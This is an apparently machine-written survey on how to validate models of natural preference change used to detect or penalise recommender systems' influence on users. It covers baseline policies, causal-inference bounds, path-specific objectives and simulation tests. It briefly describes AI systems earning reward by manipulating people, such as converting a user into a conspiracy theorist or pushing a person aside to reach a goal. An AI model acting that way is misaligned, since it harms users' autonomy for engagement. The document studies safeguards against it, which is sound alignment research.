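# Validating models of natural preference change when the counterfactual preferences cannot be observed

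## The model to be checked and the preferences nobody can observe

A recommender system is software that selects a few videos, articles or products to show a user from a catalogue too large to browse. Its selections depend on the user's past choices and can also change what the user likes. In recent years, researchers have proposed ways to build recommenders, and AI systems more generally, that gain nothing by changing people's preferences. Several of these proposals compare how a person's preferences change with the system to how they would have changed without it. A model estimates the change without the system, and it is not obvious how to check whether that model is right.

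Nora, a hypothetical user, installs a video app in January and watches mostly cooking, with a little politics. By December she watches politics most evenings and finds cooking videos dull. The platform has a year's record of what it showed her and what she picked, and it could have surveyed her at both ends of the year. But it cannot learn from logs or surveys what she would have liked in December after a year of different recommendations, because she never had that year.

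Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes. Each person has an outcome for every treatment they might receive, but researchers see only the outcome of the treatment that person received. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to people who compare pairs of chatbot answers, where researchers see only the choice between the two answers shown. Nora's case is harder because a researcher could show someone another pair of answers tomorrow but cannot have Nora relive her year.

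Even the preferences that can be observed are measured imperfectly. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people favoured AI drafts for emails that take more effort, but believed that urgency drove their decisions. Surveying these people about their preferences would therefore have given a different result from logging their choices.

### Preferences and how they move

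In philosophy, a preference is a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) contrasts this mental notion with the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to define preferences by choices alone, which most economists did not adopt. If preferences are choices, Nora's preferences changed as soon as her viewing did, and there are no hidden preferences to model.

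Most researchers on preference change take a broad version of the mental view. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, count as a preference any process, conscious or automatic, that brings about liking or disliking. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, separate preferences into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. A model could be right about what Nora wants to watch tonight and have no bearing on what she thinks matters in life.

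The best-known formal version is in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, where Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represent a user's preferences at a given time as a list of numbers, *u*, and each item as a matching list, *x*. The item's value to the user is the sum of the products of matching entries, *u* · *x*. This version is narrow because, as they concede, *u* stands for whatever drives behaviour at the moment and is not well suited to capturing long-term preferences.

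A preference-dynamics model predicts how a person's preferences change over time, given what they are exposed to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nora's liking for cooking and politics is (0.8, 0.2) in January and (0.2, 0.9) in December, after using the deployed system. To separate the system's effect from natural change, a designer first chooses a baseline policy, the default behaviour that stands in for "without the system's influence". Say the model predicts (0.6, 0.3) for Nora's December under that policy. These are her counterfactual preferences, the ones she would have had under a policy she did not experience. Her natural preference change is the move from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.3). The induced shift is the difference between her December preferences under the deployed system and under the baseline policy, which is 0.4 less for cooking and 0.6 more for politics.

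A report of an induced shift should also say when the shift was measured, because it may not last. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people talked with one of three commercial chatbots. Immediately afterwards, their stated value priorities had moved towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points relative to a control group, but at a later measurement the difference was close to zero. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) moved from short laboratory sessions to a month-long study with OpenAI because a choice made right after a conversation may reflect only how recent the conversation is.

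### Why designers want the natural change

A system trained to maximise long-run engagement can score better by making its users easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example. The system loses 100 points when it first shows Bob conspiracy content, because he dislikes it. But the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system then gains 100 points each time it shows him more. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him.

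Some objectives penalise departure from natural change. In the 2022 proposal by Carroll and colleagues, the penalty depends on how much the items a user picked are worth under the preferences the system produced and how much they would be worth under natural ones. When Nora picks a pure politics video in December, it is worth 0.9 under her actual preferences and 0.3 under her natural ones, a gap of 0.6. If the model had wrongly put her natural liking for politics at 0.8, the gap would shrink to 0.1 and nearly all of the system's influence would go unpenalised. If the model had put it at 0, the system would be penalised for a change that Nora was going to make anyway.

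Other objectives score actions as if preferences had evolved naturally. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats preferences as a "delicate" part of the world, hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. It trains the system only on the rewards its actions bring without going through the delicate part, which is given the values it would have had under a default. Conspiracy content then loses 100 points at every step, because Bob never comes to like it under the default. The system may still change Bob's preferences as a side effect, but doing so no longer increases its reward.

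Neither approach determines which changes are bad. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that people welcome some of the shifts a recommender causes. Nora, for example, may be glad that she now follows politics. Ashton and Franklin want systems to learn people's preferences about their own preferences, and to ask for consent before showing people anything that would change what they prefer. The objection seems right, and it means that a validated model can show how large an induced shift is but not whether the shift is good. Their remedy still needs a preference-dynamics model, because a system can ask Nora's permission for a change only if it can predict the change.

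### Four baselines, four meanings of "natural"

Carroll and colleagues begin their 2022 account of natural preference change with an ideal user who can see the whole catalogue, process all of it, and steer their own development. Nobody can collect data from such a user, so they substitute a recommender that shows random items, which at least are not chosen to serve a policy's objective. "Natural" then means whatever happens to a person shown a random sample of the catalogue. If most of the catalogue is celebrity gossip, a user's "natural" preferences are the ones they would develop after seeing mostly gossip. Random recommendations can also cause some drift themselves, as they did in a simulation by Farquhar and colleagues in which users grow fonder of whatever they see. The great practical advantage of this baseline is that a platform can test it by giving random recommendations to some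 real users and comparing their later preferences with the model's prediction.

Farquhar and colleagues prefer a more general option, in which the designer picks any default policy they trust and simulates how preferences would evolve under it. The default could be a random recommender, a newest-first feed or a list chosen by editors. Which default deserves trust depends on the context, and for an AI tutor Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison may be a human tutor. Carroll and colleagues (2024) use an "inaction policy", under which the system does nothing, but acknowledge that this is hard to define in practice. For Nora, doing nothing could mean an app with only a search box, or no app at all, in which case she might spend the year on a rival app with its own recommender. Researchers could study the first case with an experiment inside the platform, but for the second they would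 need to study people who leave it. Evidence about one case would be of little use for the other, and no experiment can show that the default deserved the designer's trust.

A designer who cannot simulate a default policy may instead write down a rule for how preferences drift. Farquhar and colleagues say that this works if the designer knows how preferences tend to evolve naturally, but that is what is in doubt. In their simulation, the rule was that each user's preference for their favourite topic strengthens slightly at every step. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) instead gives each person an innate opinion, to which they drift back as they wind down their use of the platform. For Nora, the first rule predicts a growing love of cooking, while the second leaves her preferences where they started. The two rules therefore give different estimates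 of the induced shift from the same December measurement. Validation has to test the rule itself, through repeated measurements of people whom the recommender does not reach.

The simplest baseline holds preferences fixed at their starting value. Farquhar and colleagues say it suits cases where the designer can record that value and expects little change. Some preferences do seem that steady. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed people the statements they had written in 2023 about how they wanted AI models to behave, and about two years later 92.0% agreed that the statements still held. Over the same period, the share who used such models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. The result is only partly encouraging, because it is easier to agree with one's own old words than to produce them again. Most of these people had also increased their use of AI in the meantime, so the result doesn't show whether their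 preferences would have been as steady without that exposure.

A frozen baseline can also serve as a fixed reference, without any claim that Nora's preferences would have stayed the same. Then only the January measurement needs checking. The drawback is that the objective treats all change as suspect, including change the system didn't cause. Carroll and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper that a system that optimises for a person's initial preferences can lock them in.

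### Three claims inside one model

Whatever the baseline, the model makes three separate claims, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

One assumption is the choice model, the rule that links hidden preferences to observed choices. Carroll and colleagues (2022) assume that a user's chance of picking an item grows exponentially with its value to them, and also depends on how common the item is among those on offer. A separate parameter sets how consistently the user follows their preferences. If Nora picks politics seven times in ten, she may like it a lot but choose inconsistently, or like it mildly but choose consistently. Franklin and colleagues note that choices cannot distinguish these two cases without added assumptions.

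Another claim is about how preferences change under the deployed system, where viewing can change even if preferences don't. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) models a platform that underestimates how much a user likes some category and changes its policy only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of changing it. If feedback from a temporary push for the category moves the platform's estimate far enough, the platform updates its policy, and the user keeps consuming more of the category after the push ends, even though their underlying preference has stayed constant. In the logs, this user could look much like one whose preference had changed. Ashton and Franklin add that the system may have taught its users to behave in ways that raise its score.

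The remaining claim, about how preferences move under the baseline policy, matters most and has the least data to support it. In the 2022 method, a neural network learns from past records to infer a user's current preferences. The choice model turns each inference into a predicted choice, which can be checked against the record. To forecast preferences under a different policy, the designer lets that policy offer items, has the network simulate a choice, adds the choice to the user's history and repeats. The method did well in simulation, where the true preferences are known. But a forecast of Nora's December preferences under random recommendations would depend on a long series of simulated choices, in histories unlike any she has had. Carroll and colleagues hope to address this with training data gathered under many diverse policies. Without such data, a model could predict Nora's choices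 well under the deployed recommender and still be badly wrong about the baseline.

### Four levels of success

How much the model has to get right depends on what the designer wants from it. The least demanding goal is to predict choices, such as which video Nora will pick tonight given what she has seen and what is on offer. Anyone with the logs can score these predictions. Carroll and colleagues (2022) take success here as grounds for some confidence in the inferred preferences behind the choices. That is fair, but the confidence should be limited because two models with different hidden preferences can predict the same clicks.

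A stronger result is to correctly predict the mean preference of many users under the baseline policy. Randomisation helps because the average preference of users randomly assigned to the baseline estimates what the average would have been for everyone else. Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on influence that concerns such averages, capping the distance between expected preferences under the system and under the baseline, both at each step and in total.

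An average can hide changes in individual preferences. Suppose that under the baseline a hundred users would all have a liking for politics of 0.5, and that under the system fifty end up at 0.1 and fifty at 0.9. The average is still 0.5, but the system has split the group in two. Detecting the split requires a model that predicts how preferences are spread across the group. One objective in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues requires such a prediction, since it permits only policies under which the whole distribution of preference paths matches the natural one. They warn that a rule this strict may leave the system with few options other than doing nothing.

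The strongest form of success is to get one person's counterfactual right. Suppose that fifty users in a hundred would be keen on politics under the baseline, and that fifty are keen under the system. The system may have changed nobody, or it may have changed all hundred by making every enthusiast lose interest and everyone else gain it. The average and the spread are the same in both cases. The 2022 penalty doesn't need individual counterfactuals because it is linear in natural preferences, so for Nora it would be enough to know the average natural preferences of people with her history. The claim that the app gave Nora her taste for politics does need her individual counterfactual, which no experiment can supply directly. If she is assigned to the baseline in January, nobody can observe what she would have preferred after a year with the recommender.

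## What theory says any data could establish

Y(1) is Nora's liking for politics in December after a year with the deployed system, and Y(0) is her liking after a year under the baseline policy. The induced shift is Y(1) − Y(0), which is 0.6 in the invented numbers used so far. Nobody can observe both values for the same person, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

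Holland describes two ways around the problem. A researcher can assume that something stays the same, for instance that laboratory equipment will respond today as it did yesterday. Or the researcher can estimate an average effect over many people instead of the effect on one person. Both depend on assumptions that are usually untestable.

### What random assignment reveals

Suppose a platform randomly assigns half of its new users to the deployed system and half to the baseline for a year. The difference in average liking for politics between the two groups then estimates the average effect of the system. The trial also shows the full distribution of preferences under each policy.

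Random assignment is not enough by itself. In their review of the field in *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) add that each treatment must be well defined and that one person's outcome must not depend on the treatment other people get. Vaccines are a familiar case where the second condition fails, because a person's risk of infection depends on how many neighbours have been vaccinated. It could also fail for recommenders. If a user with the system sends political videos to a friend on the baseline, the friend's December preferences no longer show what they would have been without the system. Even a random feed draws on a catalogue that creators may have filled with videos to suit the deployed recommender.

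An average effect describes Nora only if the system changes everyone by the same amount. Holland points out that researchers can partly check this by estimating the average effect separately in several groups of users. If the estimates differ, the effect isn't constant, but if they agree, it could still vary among the people within each group.

Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which the average effect differs greatly from the effect in an individual case. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. On average, guessing tails instead of heads gains you nothing, but on that flip it would have won you $10,000. The claim that the app gave Nora her taste for politics is also about an individual case.

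### From 10% to 70%

Suppose the year-long trial finds that 40% of users like politics under the system and 30% like it under the baseline. The designer wants to know how many users would have a different preference under one policy than under the other. Let *j* be the share who would like politics under both. Then 0.4 − *j* would like it only under the system and 0.3 − *j* only under the baseline, so the share whose preference differs is

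(0.4 − *j*) + (0.3 − *j*) = 0.7 − 2*j*.

The trial only puts limits on *j*. The people who like politics under both policies cannot outnumber those who like it under the baseline, so *j* is at most 0.3. It can be as low as 0, because overlap is unavoidable only when the two percentages add up to more than 100%, and here they don't. For any two shares *p* and *q*, the overlap lies between max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and min(*p*, *q*). These limits are the Fréchet bounds, which *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) applies to this case of two treatments and a yes-or-no outcome. Under these bounds, the share of people whose preference differs between the two policies could be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

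| | Largest overlap (*j* = 0.3) | Smallest overlap (*j* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Like politics under both policies | 30% | 0% |
| Only under the system | 10% | 40% |
| Only under the baseline | 0% | 30% |
| Under neither | 60% | 30% |
| **Preference differs** | **10%** | **70%** |

Both columns would produce the same trial results. A larger sample would make the 40% and 30% estimates more precise but would not narrow the range between 10% and 70%. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) notes that randomisation does not help either, because it provides no information about how the two outcomes pair up within a person.

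Background information about users can narrow the bounds. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) applies the bounds separately to each kind of user and averages the results. Suppose the platform divides its users into two equal halves by what they watched in the week before the trial. Among those who watched a lot of news, 70% like politics under the system and 55% under the baseline. Among the rest, the figures are 10% and 5%. The overall percentages are still 40% and 30%, but the share whose preference differs is now at most 45%.

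The lower limit can also change. Suppose instead that the system raises the share who like politics from 20% to 60% in the first half and lowers it from 40% to 20% in the second half. Then at least 40% of the first half and at least 20% of the second must have a different preference, or at least 30% overall.

Kallus studies the share of people whom a change makes worse off, which corresponds here to the 0.3 − *j* who lose a liking for politics. He also proves that, even with background information about users, data can determine this share exactly only if the outcome for every kind of user is perfectly predictable under at least one of the two policies, and no platform can predict people's tastes that well.

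Otherwise the designer needs an assumption about the pairing. One such assumption is monotonicity, which means the system never removes a liking that a user would have had under the baseline. The overlap is then 0.3, and exactly 10% of users have a different preference. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) treats monotonicity as a commitment researchers make on substantive grounds, since no trial can measure the quantity it sets to zero.

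*Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) considers a related assumption, comonotonicity, under which people ranked by keenness keep the same order under both policies. This is plausible when two treatments differ only in dose or delivery, such as a short and a long version of the same programme. Comonotonicity also gives 10% in the example. The answer is 70% if the order is reversed, as it might be when two treatments suit opposite kinds of people, and 46% if the two outcomes are statistically independent.

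None of these assumptions seems safe for the comparison designers care about. Two strengths of personalisation might count as two doses of one treatment, but a personalised feed and a random one hardly do. The personalised feed could put some people off politics by showing them too much of it, while the random feed could introduce politics to people who would otherwise have kept seeing posts about cooking. Unless designers have specific evidence against such cases, they should report the range.

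Experiments can measure some counterfactual quantities that researchers used to think were inaccessible. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, work out which ones physical experiments can sample directly. For instance, a platform could record which feed each user is about to choose and then assign feeds at random. It would learn how people who wanted the personalised feed turn out without it, but only as a group.

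### Trying both policies on the same person

Giving Nora both policies, one after the other, would show the platform her response to each if two assumptions held. Temporal stability means that the response to a condition doesn't depend on when it comes. Causal transience means that neither the earlier condition nor the act of measuring its result affects the later response. In Holland's example of a case where this approach works, someone flicks a light switch on and off and seems to learn both outcomes for the same room.

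The assumption of causal transience fits preferences poorly. In the 2022 model by Carroll and colleagues, a user's internal state at each step depends on their state at the step before, so the model includes carry-over, an effect of past exposure that remains after the exposure ends. Suppose Nora's liking for politics rises from 0.2 to 0.6 over six months with the system, then falls to 0.55 after six more months of random recommendations. A designer who took 0.55 as Nora's baseline outcome would conclude that the system had raised her liking by only 0.05. If she would have been at 0.25 after six months of random recommendations from the start, the true effect was 0.35.

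Medical researchers who give a patient two drugs in turn often leave a gap between them, called a washout period, so that the effects of the first drug can fade. For Nora, a washout would have to return her preferences to where they would have been if she had never used the system. Returning them to where they were in January wouldn't be enough, because they would have changed since then anyway. Only a model of natural preference change could be used to estimate where they would have been, and that is the model being tested. Whatever Nora watches during the washout, even if it is nothing, also introduces its own baseline. Most importantly, a washout only works for effects that fade, while a designer worried about manipulation is mainly looking for shifts that last.

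Temporal stability is doubtful too, because an election in the autumn could raise interest in politics under whichever policy came second. The platform can correct for this in averages by randomising the order of the policies. Half the users start with the system and half with the baseline, so the election comes at the same stage for both groups. Researchers can also use this design to check the washout. If the two groups still differ on average at the end of the gap, carry-over remains. If they don't, carry-over may be absent, or its effects on different users may cancel out. Researchers have measured carry-over on the social network X, but these measurements show how long an average effect lasts and cannot show how Nora's preferences would have changed over the same year under the other policy.

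Holland also suggests finding a second unit that would respond exactly as the first would. Laboratory scientists prepare samples until they look identical in every relevant way. A platform could look for a user whose logs match Nora's and put that person on the baseline. But two people with identical logs can have different friends, jobs and reading habits, so a match would make the assumption of identical responses more plausible without proving it.

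### Effects that travel along some paths only

Farquhar and colleagues want to reward a system only for effects that don't pass through the user's preferences. A path-specific effect is one transmitted along only some of the routes from cause to outcome. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) illustrates the idea with AZT, a harsh AIDS drug. In its simplified model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which calls for antibiotics, and headaches, which call for painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers each affect survival directly. A doctor who suspects that AZT and antibiotics interact badly might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT.

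No experiment can answer this question in general, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. The doctor would need to know whether a patient would have pneumonia with AZT, to work out the direct effect, and whether the same patient would have it without AZT, to work out the antibiotics they would get. As before, trials don't reveal both for the same patient. Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a "recanting witness", because one route requires its value with AZT and the other its value without. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so the doctor needs to know only what headaches patients would have without AZT.

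Avin and colleagues prove the general rule. No collection of experiments determines the path-specific effect if there is a recanting witness, but experiments do determine it if there is none and the random influences on different variables are independent.

For a recommender, the witness can be something the system is allowed to influence, such as how often a user visits. Farquhar and colleagues think it fine for a system to earn a user's loyalty through good service. Today's video may bring Nora back more often this week, and her extra visits produce clicks, which the objective should count. But they also expose her to more videos, which changes her preferences, and the objective should leave out the effects of that change. To compute this objective, the designer needs to know how often Nora would visit after today's video and how often the same Nora would visit under the default. The problem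 doesn't arise over a single time step, because the visits have no time to affect her preferences. Farquhar and colleagues accept that beyond one step, experiments cannot identify the effects their objective needs.

Avin and colleagues prove the impossibility by constructing two models that no experiment can distinguish. In the example of Nora's app, both models have three equally common kinds of user, but they differ in how each kind responds to a video.

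| Kind of user | Model 1: visits under the default, then after the video | Model 2: visits under the default, then after the video |
|---|---|---|
| A | rare, then frequent | frequent, then frequent |
| B | frequent, then rare | frequent, then rare |
| C | frequent, then rare | rare, then rare |

In both models, two-thirds of users visit frequently under the default and one-third after the video. But the video changes everyone's behaviour in Model 1 and only a third of users' in Model 2. Avin and colleagues then add a later outcome that depends on the witness through two routes. When one route carries the witness's value under the default and the other carries its value after the video, the outcome is certain in one model and has a probability of 5/6 in the other. A designer using the path-specific objective would therefore get different scores from two models that fit every possible experiment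 equally well.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Avin and colleagues mention an exception to their result for linear models, where every influence is a constant multiple of its cause. The average outcome then depends only on the witness's average value along each route, so the pairing no longer matters. Few people would expect the influences involving visits and preferences to be linear.

Farquhar and colleagues point to counterfactual independence, which usually means that the random influences on different variables are independent. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) credit Judea Pearl with the insight that this is enough to identify a simple direct effect. It isn't enough here, since the two models above already satisfy it. The independence would also have to hold between two values of the same variable, so that knowing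 how often Nora visits after the video wouldn't help predict how often she would have visited under the default. That is implausible for real people, because someone who opens an app every day under one policy probably opens it often under another.

A more cautious designer could compute bounds. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) does this for a related effect, using the fact that the separate distributions of two values limit how those values can pair up. For a witness with *p* possible values, the separate distributions leave (*p* − 1)² of the pairing probabilities undetermined. That is one unknown probability if the designer classes visits only as rare or frequent, and 81 if the designer distinguishes ten levels.

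Robins and colleagues instead divide the treatment into components that an experimenter could vary separately. A platform might vary the production quality of its videos while keeping the topics the same, and measure the effect in an ordinary experiment. This would establish an effect of quality, but not the effect that Farquhar and colleagues need, because the visits that better videos attract would still change preferences.

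These problems don't arise in a simulator, because the designer writes the rules and controls the random numbers. The designer can run a simulated user under the default, record how the user's preferences evolve, then return to the starting point, take a different action with the same random numbers, and compute the reward using the recorded preferences. This gives both values of the witness for the same simulated person. But the designer's program determines how those values are paired, and each of the two models in the table could be turned into a simulator that agrees with all the experimental data.

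Farquhar and colleagues reply that their method removes the incentive to change preferences even when the estimate is inaccurate. In their simplest example, a person blocks an agent's short path to an ice cream. The short path earns 10 points, but the long path earns only 1 because the ice cream melts on the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With the path-specific objective, training scores the agent as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing. This works because the person's assumed position doesn't depend on what the agent does. The same holds for a recommender, even if the preferences used for scoring are not the ones Nora would have had.

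The reply is correct about incentives, but an inaccurate estimate still does damage. A system trained on the assumption that Nora would naturally love celebrity gossip will learn to offer her gossip, and she may come to like it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended side effects are harmless, which they consider hard to prove. Their reply also doesn't help a designer who needs the estimate to penalise induced shifts, as Carroll and colleagues do, or to report their size.

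### What an ideal experiment could reach

Suppose a platform could randomly assign millions of users to the baseline or the deployed system for a full year, with nobody dropping out or influencing anyone else, and could measure preferences exactly. It could then test the model's predictions of individual choices under both policies. It could also test the predicted mean and full distribution of preferences under the baseline, for all users or for those who began the year like Nora. If it measured the baseline users every month, it could learn the distribution of whole preference paths, because that requires following each person under only one policy. If the measure were inexact, the experiment would yield distributions of clicks or survey answers, and the designer would still need a choice model to infer preferences from them.

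The experiment could therefore achieve three of the four levels of success. For the fourth, individual counterfactuals, it would give only a range, which is sometimes narrow enough to be useful. If 40% of people with Nora's history like politics under the system and 30% do under the baseline, the chance that someone who likes it under the system would not have liked it under the baseline is between 25% and 100%. If the figures are 90% and 30%, the chance is between 67% and 78%.

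## Tests in simulation, where the true preferences are known

Unlike Nora, a simulated user can live the same year twice. The program records the user's true preferences each time, so researchers can compare predicted counterfactual preferences with the true ones.

Carroll and colleagues tested their 2022 method in simulation because the true preferences are known there. Earlier simulation studies assumed that the rule of preference change was known. Carroll and colleagues withheld it from their model, which had to learn from the data a platform would have, namely the items offered and the items users picked.

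There is little point in testing a method on people if it cannot recover preferences in a simulation built to suit it. Success in simulation carries over to people only as far as they resemble the simulated users.

### The simulated users

In the 2022 simulation, each preference and each item is a direction on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user if it points the same way as their preference, 0 if it is at a right angle to it, and −1 if it points the opposite way. At each step the recommender offers a mix of item types, and the user must pick one.

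The rule for how preferences change comes from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to have. A simulated user guesses what future feeds will contain, overestimating the share of whatever is common now. After a mix of 60% cooking and 40% politics, the user expects about 77% cooking. The user then tends to adopt preferences that would make the expected feed more enjoyable, though enjoyment under their current preferences gets nine-tenths of the weight.

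All users start near 130° on the circle. They choose more consistently when their preferences are near 80°, and most consistently near 270°. Consistent users generate more engagement. Under random recommendations, users tend to drift towards 80°. Carroll and colleagues also trained a policy by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise long-run reward. This policy drove users to 270°, and a short-sighted policy that maximised only the reward from the next step did the same to a lesser degree. They designed the simulation to produce this result, and they acknowledge that not every real platform would give a system the same incentive.

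### Learning preferences from choices

The method treats the user as a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes step by step and affects what an observer sees. The hidden state contains the user's preferences and anything else that drives their behaviour, such as their expectations of the feed. The observations are the offers and the choices. Anyone who knew the rules by which the state changes could calculate the exact probability of each preference from a user's history. No method could do better from the same data, so Carroll and colleagues used this calculation as their benchmark.

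Their own network, a transformer of the type behind most language models, does not know the rules. It gives probabilities for the user's next preference, *u*, and the choice model converts these into probabilities for the next choice:

P(choice | offer, history) = Σ P(choice | *u*, offer) × P(*u* | history), summed over all possible *u*.

Suppose the network gives a 70% chance that Nora prefers cooking and a 30% chance that she prefers politics. If cooking fans pick a certain cooking video 90% of the time and politics fans pick it 20% of the time, the predicted chance that Nora picks it is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. Training adjusts the network to make the predicted probability of users' actual choices as high as possible, and never uses their true preferences.

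To forecast preferences under a new policy, the designer averages many simulated futures, all starting from the user's current state, which the deployed system has already influenced. Estimating what Nora would have liked if she had never used that system requires going back to January. Carroll and colleagues add two networks to do this. One estimates a user's initial preferences from their later choices. The other predicts how preferences would have developed from that estimate under a different policy.

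The second network is trained to reconstruct each user's actual history from their estimated initial preferences, because there are no real counterfactuals to train on. This loses some information, since the estimate leaves out every part of the hidden state except preferences. If two users had the same initial preferences but different expectations of the feed, the network could not use that difference in its forecast.

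### How close the predictions came

The data were 10,000 histories of ten steps each, 7,500 for training and 2,500 for testing. The model predicted preferences one step ahead about as well as exact inference did.

Carroll and colleagues then tested the model with a choice model that was wrong about how consistently users choose in different parts of the circle. The predictions still came close to those of exact inference. The more accurate the choice model was, the lower the error in predicting observed choices. A platform can measure this error without observing preferences, so it could use the error to compare candidate choice models.

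However, the check only tested a wrong choice model that had the right mathematical form but the wrong settings. Different preferences can produce the same choices, but this caused no trouble here because Carroll and colleagues had assumed a suitable shape for the network's beliefs about preferences, a blend of bell curves around the circle. A designer working with real users would not know which shape to assume.

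The next test was of natural preference change. The model simulated 1,000 users under random recommendations, and the average spread of their preferences over time looked similar to that of 1,000 users who followed the true rules, so the model succeeded at predicting a population. Carroll and colleagues also tested its predictions for individuals, which was the test most like Nora's case. They took users with a history under the old policies, ran the same users from the start under random recommendations, and compared the outcome with the model's counterfactual predictions. The model did somewhat worse here than in the other tests, which they attribute to the rough estimate of initial preferences and to the change of policy.

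The training data also made both tests easier. In half of the histories, the recommender offered exactly the baseline's mix of items 80% of the time. If each step was a separate draw, about one in nine of those histories contained only baseline recommendations, or about 400 of the 7,500 used in training. Carroll and colleagues meant these data to represent a platform that had already deployed something close to the baseline. A platform that has always personalised its feed would have few such histories, so forecasting natural change would require much more extrapolation.

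### Scoring policies with the learned model

A designer would use the model to decide which policies are safe to deploy. Carroll and colleagues score a policy by adding up the value of the items it chooses under three sets of preferences: the ones users develop, the ones they started with, and their natural ones. They scored two reinforcement-learning policies, one trained for engagement alone and one with penalties for shifting preferences. The table compares the true scores with the learned model's estimates.

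| Value of chosen items under | Unpenalised, true | Unpenalised, estimated | Penalised, true | Penalised, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| **Total** | **6.33** | **8.91** | **16.05** | **14.87** |

Carroll and colleagues stress that the model ranked the two policies correctly. But it overrated the policy it was supposed to flag and underrated the safe one, so it estimated a gap of 6.0 points between them when the true gap was 9.7.

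The error is larger in the part that concerns natural change. The penalty for induced shifts is the difference between the first and third rows. For the unpenalised policy, the true difference is 8.58, but the model's estimate is 3.53, about 40% of the true value. A designer who used the model to reject any policy with a difference above 4 would have accepted this one, although its true difference was more than twice the limit. One likely reason for the underestimate is that this policy pushes users into histories that were rare in the training data.

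The learned model was good enough to help train a cautious policy, although it was poor at measuring how much an incautious one changes people's preferences. When Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised policy on users simulated by the learned model, its true score was 15.52, close to the 16.05 it reached when trained on the "real" simulated users.

These results are four years old, and nobody appears to have published a test of the method on real users since. The closest work, *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023), learned changing preferences from real records, including book data, and checked that a user's estimated preferences changed when their choices of category did, as in the case of one user who had largely lost interest in children's books. This check shows that a model can track a change that happened, but not that it can determine whether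 the change would have happened under another recommender.

### Whether people change as simulated users do

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes models of preference change learned from data from models taken from existing theory. Models taken from theory might at least make simulated users more believable. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) object that the paper by Carroll and colleagues never discusses whether Bernheim's theory applies to people using a recommender. Dylan Hadfield-Menell is an author of both papers.

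Curmei and colleagues start instead from effects that psychologists have measured. One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. In an experiment with pictures of invented products, each extra showing raised people's ratings of the products' proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Another is hedonic adaptation, in which feelings return to a personal baseline. In a study of music, people's enjoyment fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into a song.

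Each effect becomes a short equation for how a preference *p* changes after an item *v*:

- mere exposure: *p* moves by γ(*v* − *p*), a fixed fraction of the way towards the item;
- hedonic adaptation: *p* moves by γ(*b* − *p*), a fixed fraction of the way back to the baseline *b*, whatever the item was.

Suppose γ is 0.1, Nora's liking for politics is 0.2, and she watches ten videos that are purely about politics, so that *v* is 1. Under mere exposure, her liking rises to 0.72. Under hedonic adaptation with a baseline of 0.2, it stays at 0.2, and no recommender could shift it. Both equations have reasonable support in psychology, so grounding a model in psychology is not enough to determine how preferences change naturally.

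Simulation can produce testable predictions. Curmei and colleagues also model operant conditioning, in which people move towards content that turns out better than they expected and away from content that turns out worse. In simulation, this made ratings swing up and down repeatedly, while mere exposure kept them fairly steady. They know of no psychological research that reports such swings, so the prediction may come from a fault in their equation. A platform could look for the swings in its logs. Curmei and colleagues list a test on real data as the last step of their procedure and note that it was "not performed for this study".

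Two later studies compared simulated users with real records. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) simulated two years of film choices for 2,461 people under fourteen common choice rules, such as taking the top two recommendations or favouring whatever ranks highest. They then compared the genres of the simulated choices with those of films the people had actually rated highly. No rule was the best fit for more than 25.8% of users. The rule that was usually best at picking the actual films was most often the worst at matching genres. Carroll and colleagues assume one choice rule for everybody, and these results suggest that any single rule would misrepresent many people's preferences. Giving each user the rule that suited them best improved the genre match only slightly.

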